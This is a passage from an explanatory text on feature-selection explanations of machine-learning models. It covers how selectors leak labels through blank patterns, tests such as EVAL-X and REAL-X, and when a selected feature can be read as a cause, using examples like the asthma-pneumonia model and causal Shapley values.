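The predictor receives the values of the selected features and can also detect which features are blank. The selector uses the whole case to choose which features to leave blank, so the pattern of blanks can carry information beyond the selected values, which is called leakage.

In the energy example, the selector could show nothing for small buildings and only the staff figure for large ones. The predictor would learn to forecast 50 when no features are shown and 70 when the staff figure shown is 10. Every forecast would be right, and each explanation would use one feature fewer than the correct one, so the penalty on features favours this solution. But no explanation would include floor area, which determines which rule applies.

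*Have We Learned to Explain?* demonstrated leakage with MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. When L2X could select only one pixel per image, its predictor still classified 96.0% of the test images correctly. A network that used all 784 pixels got 97.8%. The selected pixel was often part of the black background, where its value gives almost no information about the digit, so the predictor could have used the pixel's position to identify the digit.

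The paper also proves that selecting one feature is enough whenever the features determine the class exactly and there are at least as many features as classes. The proof assigns a different feature to each class. The selector computes the class from the whole input and selects the feature assigned to it, and the predictor identifies the class from which feature was selected. Selecting more features would incur a larger penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution never selects more than one.

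If the class is uncertain, the selector can encode probabilities in the same way. A digit image with at most two visible pixels has 307,721 possible patterns of blanks, and each can stand for a different set of probabilities.

Another proof covers features that only decide which rule applies. If each rule uses a different set of features, the selected set already reveals the rule, so the best solution leaves out the feature that decided it. The paper's medical example is troponin, a blood test for heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal result makes heart imaging the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal result may make a chest X-ray more informative. A selector could pick the relevant image for each patient and never pick troponin.

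Ellinson and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both rules use the same other features. The selector can leave out the deciding feature whenever its value falls in one range, and the predictor can infer that range from the blank. If the feature falls in each of two ranges half the time, the selector can omit it in half of all cases without reducing accuracy.

Leakage is harder to notice when the selected feature looks sensible. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine film reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector could detect from "not great" that the review is negative, and then select "terrible", which is generally a stronger sign of a negative review. A reader would find this convincing, although "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

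*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an exact condition for avoiding leakage. The probability of selecting a set S may depend only on the values of the features in S. The leaky selector for the energy model violates this condition because it shows {staff} only when the floor area is large, and floor area is not in that set. The correct selections satisfy it because the choice between {floor area} and {floor area, staff} depends only on floor area, which is in both sets.

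### Training and testing on random masks

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes a test for leakage called EVAL-X. The test trains a separate network, the evaluator, on cases in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each feature. The pattern of hidden features is therefore unrelated to the case, so the evaluator cannot learn to predict the label from it and has to estimate p(y | x_S) from the visible values. An analyst then gives the evaluator the features that a method selected. If the evaluator predicts much less accurately than the method's own predictor, that predictor was probably using the pattern of hidden features.

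REAL-X builds the same idea into the method. Its predictor learns only from random masks, either before the selector or alongside it, so the two networks cannot agree on a code. The selector has to find features whose values are informative to that predictor. For comparison, the paper also tested BASE-X, which shares REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the two networks together. The results for the digits were:

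| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so the pixels L2X selected were almost useless without the code. BASE-X's low score suggests that REAL-X did better because of the separate training rather than its optimisation procedure.

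The paper also compared the methods on chest X-rays that showed either an enlarged heart or a normal one. The predictors of L2X, INVASE and BASE-X were at least 73% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 52% to 54% accurate on their selections, close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X did best, with an average rank of 1.08, while the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X selects medically relevant regions, but the radiologists could not tell what the network had used.

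The third test used simulated data in which the sign of one feature decides which of two formulas produces the outcome. Across three datasets, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. On the first dataset, INVASE's predictor was slightly more accurate than REAL-X's (71.3% against 70.1%), so choosing between the two methods by accuracy would have meant picking the worse explanation.

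### Random draws in place of blanks

REAL-X's predictor has to cope with every possible set of visible features, and some sets hardly ever come up in training. Coin tosses leave about 392 of 784 pixels visible and almost never leave 20, yet a useful explanation may show only 20. Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, trains the selector and predictor together and tries to prevent leakage by leaving no blanks. It gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1 and passes on a mixture,

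z = m × (actual value) + (1 − m) × (value drawn at random from the same column).

The method counts a feature as selected if m is above 0.5. During training, it gradually increases the penalty for selecting features, so that the networks learn to predict well before they have to use fewer features.

The comparison used similar simulated data with 11 independent features. In three of the datasets, the sign of the eleventh feature determines which formula applies. Each cell below gives the percentage of relevant features that the method found, then the percentage of its selected features that were irrelevant. Both are medians over 20 runs.

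| Method | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Dataset 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |
| REAL-X | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| INVASE | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| SHAP | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| LIME | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
| L2X | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |

In the three datasets without a deciding feature, Hide&Seek and INVASE were both nearly perfect, except that INVASE found only 91% of the relevant features in one of them. INVASE's lower scores in the table come almost entirely from leakage. It selected the deciding feature only about 51% of the time, close to the 50% the theory suggests. If it had always selected that feature, it would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features. Hide&Seek and REAL-X selected the deciding feature at a median rate of 100%. Hide&Seek took five seconds to train and explain 10,000 cases, compared with 76 seconds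 for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

The advantage was less consistent when the features were realistic. Ellinson and colleagues took highly correlated columns from the records of 30,000 credit card customers and generated outcomes with the same formulas. Hide&Seek had the best overall scores on the three datasets with a deciding feature, but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. On one of the simpler datasets, INVASE made no mistakes, while Hide&Seek found only 67% of the relevant features.

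Drawing each value separately is called marginal replacement, and Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out leakage. When features are correlated, a predictor could learn to detect an unlikely combination, such as 400 staff in a small branch office, and infer which value is a replacement. They did not see this happen. Even with correlations of 0.9 between all the features, Hide&Seek selected the deciding feature more than 99% of the time. This shows that one kind of leakage was absent in these simulations, but it might occur with a larger predictor or a different dataset.

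They argue that conditional draws would make leakage impossible, because the rows that reach the predictor would have the same distribution as real ones. That seems too strong. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the output equal x₁. Suppose the selector keeps x₂ and replaces x₁ when the two are equal, and otherwise replaces both. A kept x₂ always matches the output, and a replaced one matches it half the time, so x₂ now predicts the output with 75% accuracy even though it is irrelevant. The rows still have the same distribution as real ones. So even when the predictor can't recognise replacements, the selector can leak the output through its choice of which values to keep.

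The guarantee also assumes that the method keeps or replaces each feature completely. With m = 0.4, a feature counts as unselected, but the mixture still has a correlation of about 0.55 with its actual value.

### Leakage without a code

Oosterhuis and colleagues found that REAL-X leaks, although Ellinson and colleagues list it as free of leakage. The Oosterhuis team used ten yes/no features, with all 1,024 combinations equally likely, and calculated the lowest error that any leak-free method could reach with a given average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all had lower errors, which is possible only with leakage.

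This can happen without a code. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, where both are again coin tosses. A predictor trained on random masks answers 1 when it receives no features, because 1 is the average. The selector can therefore show nothing when the sum is 1 and both features when it is 0 or 2. Every answer is then right with an average of one visible feature, although a leak-free method would always need both. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the explanation is an empty list, even though the output depends on both features.

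EVAL-X can miss this kind of leakage. Puli and colleagues consider three coin tosses, a, b and c, and an outcome that equals a in 90% of cases if c is 1, and b in 90% of cases if c is 0. Suppose a selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never c itself. The evaluator's best guess is that the outcome equals the one toss it is given, and this guess is right 90% of the time, as often as that of someone who knows all three values.

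Puli and colleagues prove that the selection with the best possible EVAL-X score does not leak if the score is the average log probability and the number of features is unlimited. But with a limit of one feature, the leaky selector gets the highest score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, also found that simple ways of encoding the answer could get optimal EVAL-X scores. They judged the evaluator by measures such as accuracy, which is probably why their result does not contradict the proof. Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, which ranks every leak-free selection above every leaky one. They used it to find leakage in explanations that language models had written for the sentiment of film reviews.

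Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent leakage by selecting features in sequence. Their method, SUWR, chooses the first feature before reading any values, so the choice cannot depend on the case. It then uses that value to decide whether to stop and, if not, which feature to read next. It never drops a feature it has read. For the energy model, SUWR could give exactly the correct explanations by reading floor area first, stopping if the building is small, and otherwise reading the staff figure. In tests on simulated data with a deciding feature, SUWR always selected that feature.

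The blind first choice is a limitation, but they show that it is sometimes unavoidable. If the features can occur in any combination and an explanation may name only one, no leak-free method can adapt its choice to the case. A one-pixel explanation therefore can't be expected to name a different informative pixel for each digit.

SUWR's guarantee applies to its own predictor, which uses only the features it has read. If an engineer trains SUWR to imitate an existing model f, the selected features are enough for the imitator's prediction, but f may have used others. This limitation also applies to L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek because they all train a new predictor.

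### Fragments that keep a model confident

An analyst can avoid the second predictor by running f itself on part of an input. One way is to repeatedly remove the feature whose loss lowers the model's confidence least, stopping before the output changes or the confidence falls below a chosen level. The remaining features are called a sufficient subset.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words from a model's input without changing its prediction, a method they called input reduction. In one example, a model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. Shortening the question to the single word "did" left the model's answer unchanged and raised its confidence from 0.78 to 0.91. People's accuracy on shortened questions from the same dataset was about 32%, compared with 81% on the full questions.

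*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, remained confident when 95% of the pixels were hidden and people could no longer make out anything meaningful. The paper uses the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a model finds strong evidence for a class in patterns that make no sense to people.

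One interpretation is that such fragments show what the model actually bases its output on. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the class, whether or not people can see it, and the remaining pixels are unaltered parts of the photograph. Carter and colleagues supported this interpretation by training new networks on the fragments alone. These networks accurately classified fragments of new images, so the researchers concluded that the fragments contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

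However, the objection about leakage applies to the retraining test. A network that had processed the whole image selected which pixels to keep, so the new networks could have learned from the pixels' positions as well as their colours. *Have We Learned to Explain?* raises the same problem for retraining on selected features in general.

A mask with the same positions in every image cannot leak. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) show that an evenly spaced mask can hide 80% of the pixels and leave a classifier's performance about the same. Scattered pixels can contain enough information to identify an object, even without a code. But they argue that such a mask gives no insight into how the classifier works, and propose selecting whole regions that people can recognise. They still train the selector and classifier together and set hidden regions to zero, so their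 design does not rule out leakage.

Sufficient subsets may instead be an artefact of masking. A one-word question or a photograph with 95% of its pixels hidden is unlike ordinary training data, so the model has to extrapolate, and its confidence may have little to do with how it processes complete inputs. Feng and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained their models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. The fragments that the models then needed to keep their answers were more meaningful, and the models were as accurate as before on complete inputs.

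Hsia and colleagues changed how a film-review classifier handled fragments without changing its predictions on whole reviews. They added a detector that recognised whether the input was a whole review, only the selected words, or the review without them. Whole reviews went to the original classifier, while the detector set the confidence for fragments to whatever would give a good score. With one method of selecting words, removing the selected words lowered confidence by 0.18 in the original classifier and by 0.89 in the modified one. Even with randomly selected words, the drop grew from 0.01 to 0.65. Two models can therefore make the same predictions on every whole review and have entirely different sufficient subsets.

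Sufficient subsets can still be informative. Hsia and colleagues built their model to exploit the test, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a detector. An ordinary model given a one-word question will answer with unwarranted confidence, which matters to an engineer who wants it to handle incomplete inputs safely. But this confidence is weak evidence that the model ignored the rest of the original question.

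The definition of instance-wise selection suggests a better test of whether a fragment is sufficient. An analyst can compare the model's outputs for other complete questions that contain the same fragment, instead of blanking the other words. If "did" were sufficient, almost any question containing it would get the same answer when asked about the same passage. If the model gives different answers to "When did Astor invest?" and "What did Tesla build?", it must be using other words as well.

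More than one fragment may pass this test. Before adding the detector, Hsia and colleagues found that the original classifier's confidence in its predictions averaged 85.8% when the classifier received only the selected tenth of a review's words, and 77.7% when it received only the other nine tenths. Reviewers often express their verdict more than once, so the selected words can be enough for the prediction without being necessary.

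## When is a selected feature a cause of the outcome?

An explanation can name exactly the features that a model uses and still be no help in deciding what to change. Suppose that larger buildings have more staff and use more energy, but that the staff themselves use none. Let S be a building's size, P its staff and E its energy use, all measured as differences from their averages. S has a variance of 1, and

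P = S + noise with a variance of 0.25,

E = 2S + separate noise.

If the table has no column for size, the best linear forecast of E from P has a slope of

Cov(P, E) / Var(P) = 2 / 1.25 = 1.6.

Using P lowers the expected squared error by 1.6² × 1.25 = 3.2, which is four fifths of the reduction a perfect record of size would give. Removing the column and retraining therefore raises the error by the same amount. But hiring people does not change E, because P does not appear in the equation for E. Raskutti and colleagues define a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the probabilities of the outcome unchanged, so staff numbers are causally irrelevant here despite their high score.

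Size (S) is a confounder, and adding an accurate column for it changes the forecast to 2S, which gives staff (P) no weight. If the company records size with an error that also has a variance of 0.25, the best forecast gives recorded size and staff a weight of 8/9 each, because they are equally good measurements of true size. Staff can therefore receive half the total weight even when the table includes a column for the confounder.

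Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, simulated a similar problem in a factory. Batch size affected both energy use and the number of workers, but the number of workers had no effect on energy use. Every ordinary model still gave the number of workers substantial importance. One method, which searches for a formula, found one that used productivity and the number of workers but not batch size. Its error on ordinary test cases was only 0.75% of energy use. When Zapata Gonzalez asked how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units, the error rose to 42%, because changing the batch size could not change the formula's forecast. The same method had an error of 0.34% when it used the true causal diagram, which a real factory would not have.

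The opposite mistake is to dismiss a cause because its score is low. Suppose the number of staff in a company affects the number of computers, which in turn affects energy use, and each quantity equals the previous one plus noise. A model that predicts energy use from both staff and computers gives staff a weight of zero, even though adding one member of staff raises energy use by 1 on average. If the company had never counted its computers, the model would have to use staff alone and would give it a weight of 1.

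A feature can also help prediction because the outcome causes it. Suppose a patient's exposure X affects the severity of an infection, Y = X + noise, and severity affects temperature, T = Y + noise. X and the noise in Y each have a variance of 1, and the noise in T has a variance of 0.25. The best forecast of severity is then 0.2X + 0.8T. Cooling the patient lowers T and the forecast but does not change the infection. Including T also reduces the weight on exposure to 0.2, even though a one-unit increase in exposure raises severity by one unit.

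| Feature | Rise in error when removed | Effect of one more unit on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who use no energy, with size missing | 3.2 | 0 |
| Staff who act through computers, with computers in the model | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0 |
| Exposure, with temperature in the model | 0.02 | 1 |

These errors are for the best possible linear forecasts, so more data would not bring the two columns together.

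### What an ideal selector returns

A Markov blanket of the outcome is a set of features that makes all the others uninformative:

P(Y | blanket, all other features) = P(Y | blanket).

The smallest such set is what an ideal selector for prediction should return. In a causal diagram, it consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose the energy diagram is

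rooms ← floor area → energy use ← computers ← staff,

energy use → bill ← tariff.

The blanket is then floor area, computers, the bill and the tariff. Floor area and computers determine how much energy we should expect a building to use. The bill adds information about anything else that affected consumption, such as a boiler left on over a weekend. We need the tariff to convert the bill into energy, although the tariff by itself is unrelated to energy use in this diagram.

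Staff and rooms add no predictive information once the selector has these four features. A manager who asked for the causes of energy use would want floor area, computers and staff. The ideal selector leaves out staff and includes two features that are not causes, which is correct because its task is to predict.

The blanket also depends on which columns the dataset has. If floor area were missing, the number of rooms would enter the blanket as its substitute. The rule about causes and effects also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the diagram and not from effects that happen to cancel exactly.

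Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated a five-feature example and fitted

ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅.

The model accounted for 94% of the variance, and all five weights are about the same size, but x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause the outcome. We would expect these weights if the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, x₄ is the outcome plus noise, and x₅ is the outcome plus x₃ plus noise. Then x₁ + x₂, x₄, and x₅ − x₃ are equally noisy estimates of the outcome. The best forecast is their average, which gives x₃ a weight of −1/3 and every other feature a weight of 1/3. The direct effects of x₁ and x₂ in the simulation were 1, so even the weights of the true causes are only a third of their direct effects.

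Leaving out everything that happens after the outcome removes the bill, and the tariff is then no longer useful for prediction. If nothing relevant is missing from the table, only direct causes remain in the Markov blanket. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for features that are either 0 or 1. They switch a feature from 0 to 1 in every case, keep the other features as they are, and average the change in the model's output. This average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, assuming faithfulness, a model that gives the true probabilities, no effects of the outcome among the features, and no unobserved variables. The feature's effects must also not cancel on average, since a cause that raises the outcome in some cases and lowers it equally in others would have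 an average of zero.

The condition about unobserved variables is the hardest to meet. When a direct cause is missing from the table, Cheng and colleagues accept a proxy as a suitable substitute in an explanation, such as staff numbers in place of size. That may be reasonable for an expert checking whether a model uses sensible information, but a manager who changed staff numbers because of this explanation would save no energy.

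### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

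The diagram has two paths from asthma to death:

asthma → death,

asthma → intensive care → death.

Asthma directly raises the risk of death, but it also leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk by more. Intensive care is a mediator, and it is not among the 46 features that Caruana and colleagues list. The model's low forecast for asthmatic patients is therefore correct when they get the usual care, but dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, that 25% would die without it, and that 11% of other patients die. The model predicts a 5% risk for asthmatic patients, so a hospital that sends its lowest-risk patients home raises their risk to 25%. The hospital needs the risk under do(treatment at home), which is hard to estimate from its records if few asthmatic patients went home.

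The lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the same model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. This makes sense because an insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients already receive.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project, but the researchers judged them too risky and chose logistic regression. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns they could not see, for instance about pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive treatment.

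Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern again in records of 14,199 patients, using a model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that these patients, like the asthma patients, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. An expert can correct such a model by deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the asthma column from the data and retraining may be less safe, because the model could learn part of the pattern from a related feature such as wheezing.

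### Reading every weight in a model as an effect

Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting their curves causally, even though the curves describe the model exactly. If someone adds or removes a feature and retrains the model, the curves for the other features change. The curve for asthma may therefore change although the effect of asthma on patients has not.

A model with the right features can still invite a wrong comparison. Return to size and staff, but suppose that each unit of staff now does use one unit of energy:

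E = 2S + P + noise.

A regression on both columns gives size a weight of 2 and staff a weight of 1. The staff weight is the total effect of staff, but the size weight is only the direct effect of size, with staff held fixed. A building that is one unit larger also gets one more unit of staff, so its energy use rises by 3. To estimate this total effect, the analyst has to leave staff out of the regression. A bar chart of the two weights therefore compares a direct effect with a total effect, and someone who wants the total effect of every feature may need a separate model for each.

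A feature's direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) studied house values and distance from employment centres in the Boston Housing data. Houses farther out were worth more, but when Zhao and Hastie held the other features fixed in a random forest, greater distance lowered the predicted value, mainly very close to the centres. They interpret this to mean that people pay more to live near the centre if two districts are otherwise alike, but that central districts have disadvantages such as more crime. Distance matters in both analyses, so knowing only that it matters does not let a planner predict whether prices would rise or fall.

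Importance scores also do not show which features are confounders. In *ConfoundingSHAP*, Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature can score highly in a model of who gets a treatment without affecting the outcome except through that treatment. They propose scoring confounding directly. For a set of features, they take the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people who are alike on those features, and subtract the average causal effect for the same people. The remainder is confounding bias, which they divide among the features using Shapley values. In the example where staff use no energy, the corresponding bias is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6, all of it due to size. The method works only if adjusting for the full set of features removes confounding, so it can show which recorded features matter for removing it but cannot reveal a missing one.

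### What justifies a causal reading

The most reliable way to justify a causal reading is an experiment. If the company assigned staff to buildings by lottery, staff numbers would no longer depend on building size. The slope of energy use on staff would then be 0 if staff use no energy and 1 if each unit of staff uses one unit of energy. But the lottery justifies a causal reading only for staff, not for the other features in the model. The analyst also has to leave out anything that staff affect, such as computers, or the model may again give staff no weight.

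Without an experiment, the analyst needs a causal diagram. Zhao and Hastie show how to combine one with a partial dependence plot, which takes three steps:

1. Set the feature of interest to the same value x in every row, leaving the other columns alone.
2. Run f on all the rows and average the outputs.
3. Repeat this for other values of x and plot the averages.

This is marginal replacement with only one feature kept. With C for the other features, the plot shows

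E[f(x, C)],

averaged over all rows. Back-door adjustment, the recipe used earlier to predict the effect of do(staff = 100), is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[E(Y | X = x, C)],

where the outer average is also over all rows. The two are equal if f gives the true average outcome for every combination of features and C meets two conditions. No feature in C may be an effect of X, direct or indirect. And C must block every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. In the example where staff use no energy, the path is staff ← size → energy use. A model with both columns gives a flat plot for staff, which is the correct answer. A model with only the staff column gives a slope of 1.6, because nothing blocks the path through size.

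Janzing and colleagues justified the same calculation as an explanation of the model's output by considering an intervention on its inputs. Their argument requires no assumptions about buildings, but interpreting the plot as showing an effect on the outcome requires all of the assumptions above. The plot looks the same whether or not those assumptions hold.

Zhao and Hastie applied the method to 39,797 online news articles. Editors usually settle the tone of a title near the end of the publication process, so the tone probably does not affect the other features. Articles with strongly positive or negative titles got up to 30% more shares in a simple comparison, but the effect was no more than 10% in the partial dependence plot. Even this estimate may be too high if dramatic events lead to both emotional titles and more sharing, and the recorded features do not fully capture how dramatic an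 event was.

Zhao and Hastie also looked at the effect of air pollution on Boston house values. The plots were mostly flat until pollution reached a fairly high level, where values dropped. They leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding. Extrapolation is another possible source of error, because the method may run the model on combinations that hardly exist in the data, such as clean city centres and polluted suburbs. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses, and testing these with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

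A correct diagram also does not guarantee accurate answers. Zapata Gonzalez tested models on four more simulated datasets with known diagrams. Using the diagram reduced the what-if error of every type of model by more than six percentage points. But the lowest typical error was still 104% of the size of the true values, so always answering zero on the test's standardised scale would have been slightly more accurate.

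### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

Shapley values can take account of effects between features. Suppose that a model adds staff and computers together, f(x, m) = x + m, and that computers equal staff plus noise, with a variance of 1 for both staff and noise. A building has x = 2 and m = 3, measured from the averages, so the model's output is 5 above average. There are several ways to divide the 5:

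| Type of Shapley value | Staff | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Causal | 3 | 2 |
| Asymmetric, staff first | 4 | 1 |

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines the causal version, in which the value of a set of features is the expected output after someone sets those features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where S is again a set of features. Setting staff to 2 raises the expected number of computers to 2 as well, so the expected output is 4. Setting computers to 3 does not affect staff, so the expected output is 3. Staff therefore add 4 when they come first and 5 − 3 = 2 when they come second, and the average is 3. Conditional replacement differs because a building with m = 3 probably has more staff than average, which gives computers credit for something they did not cause.

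*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead drops the requirement to treat equally informative features equally, so an analyst can use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. With conditional replacement, staff then get the full 4 and computers get the remaining 1. Putting effects first would favour the immediate causes of the output. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), an analyst who knows only one cause can still use the method by putting that cause first and averaging over all orders of the other features.

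Both methods depend on what the user knows. *shapr* (2025) describes software for computing them, in which the user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify for each group whether hidden common causes explain the correlations within it. If they do, setting one feature leaves the others in the group unchanged. If the features influence one another, setting one changes the others too. Putting all the features in a single group therefore gives marginal Shapley values if the user assumes hidden common causes, and conditional Shapley values if the user assumes that the features influence one another. In this setting, the dispute over how to replace a removed feature is partly about why features are correlated.

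*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) draws the same distinction for curves. A partial dependence plot shows how the output changes when one feature changes and the others keep their values, while a total dependence plot also includes the effect of any changes that feature causes in the others. For the building above, one more unit of staff raises the output by 1 in the partial plot and by 2 in the total plot.

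A causal Shapley value measures how a real-world change in a feature would affect the model's output, not the outcome itself. Suppose a model forecasts a building's energy use as 1.6P, where P is the number of staff, but the staff use no energy. Changing P changes the forecast, so P gets all the credit, even if the user supplies a perfect causal diagram. Whether energy use would also change depends on whether the model has the right relationship between P and energy use.

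### Finding the causes of a model's output

Some explanations have to use concepts that are not inputs to the model. A bird classifier receives pixels, but an ornithologist wants to know whether it responds to wing shape or wing colour, which occupy the same pixels. The argument that inputs cause outputs no longer applies, because wing shape may be associated with the output only through another property of the picture. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) address this with FCI, an algorithm that looks for causal structure in data and allows for hidden common causes.

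The analyst needs a table of images with human descriptions of each one and the model's output. FCI starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes a link when two variables are independent given some of the others, and uses the pattern of deletions to work out which directions the remaining links can have. Sani and colleagues add only the rule that a model's output cannot change what is in the picture. A link between a description and the output can then mean one of three things:

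- The described property is a cause of the output.
- The two have a hidden common cause, and the property does not affect the output.
- The property may be a cause, but the data do not rule out a hidden common cause.

Sani and colleagues tested this on artificial images of bars, circles and triangles, with a classifier whose output depended only on horizontal and vertical bars. Triangles were more common in images with horizontal bars, so they were associated with the output. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the table. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and attributed the association with triangles to a hidden common cause, from which an auditor could infer that the table was missing a variable.

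They also show that Shapley values with causal adjustment can fail in this situation. In their example, the output includes the product of two properties, and the analyst's table omits one of them. The other property can then get a score of zero even though its correct score is nonzero.

The results for real images are harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer. Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort birds into nine groups and ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most consistently as possible causes, which is plausible. For a pneumonia classifier, three findings from radiologists' reports appeared most consistently: collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung, and infiltration. However, they used only 240 X-rays, and chose the 120 without pneumonia from images whose reports listed no findings. None of these comparison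 images therefore had any of the seven findings in the table, which ties the findings to pneumonia more closely than in ordinary patients.

FCI assumes faithfulness, and it may return only "possible causes" when the data are not enough to identify definite ones. Its conclusions here concern the causes of the classifier's output, not of the disease. Sani and colleagues assume that the disease produces the findings, which then affect the image and the classifier, so draining the fluid from a patient's chest might change the classifier's output but would not cure the pneumonia.

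### Advice to people who are scored

Lenders often tell rejected applicants which features lowered their score. An applicant can read this as advice on how to get a loan or on how to become better able to repay one. The experiment with LendingClub data tested only the first reading, because it measured the change in predicted risk.

A feature's slope in a model can differ from its effect on the outcome, as we can see by reusing the numbers for size and staff. Let S now be an applicant's financial stability, P the balance in their savings account, and E their ability to repay. Stability affects both P and E, but the lender sees only the balance, so its model gives the balance a slope of 1.6. An applicant who borrows one unit from a relative and deposits it just before applying raises the model's prediction by 1.6 points without becoming any better able to repay.

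If many applicants do this, the score becomes less accurate. Suppose they add amounts that have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to their stability. The variance of P rises from 1.25 to 2.25, and the best slope after retraining falls to 2 / 2.25, or about 0.89. The balance then reduces the squared error by about 1.8 instead of 3.2. Real savings raise an applicant's score less than before, because the lender is less able to distinguish them from added money.

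Advice based on a model can also fail to raise a person's score. Molnar and colleagues point out that changing one feature in the real world may change others, which importance scores cannot take into account without causal assumptions. Suppose a lender gives two points for every extra 1,000 in salary and three points for every year in the current job. Someone who has been in a job for four years moves to one that pays 5,000 more. They gain 10 points for the higher salary but lose 12 because their years in the job reset to zero, so their score falls by 2.

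The explanation may leave out useful advice. A course on managing debt could help people repay their loans by reducing what they owe, but if the model uses their current debt, it may give no weight to whether they attended the course. A lender can find out what would change its decision by running the model with different inputs. To find out whether the course helps people repay, the lender could offer places at random and compare repayment rates between people who were offered a place and people who weren't.

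## Why do models rely on features unrelated to the outcome?

A model can become more accurate by using a feature that has no association with the outcome. The electricity tariff in the Markov blanket was one example, since a model needs it only to work out energy use from a bill. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it suppresses noise in another feature, in this case the variation in bills that comes from prices.

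### A blood test after breakfast

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. C follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate.

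Suppose the reading is 135. If the doctor doesn't know what the patient ate, the expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, and the variance is 0.4² × 25² + 10² = 200 in either case. A reading of 135 is then 3.3 times as likely with diabetes as without it. Since only 15% of patients have diabetes, the probability that this patient has it is about 0.37.

If the doctor knows C, the probability is

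P(Y = 1 | G, C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4(G − 0.4C − 109.3))).

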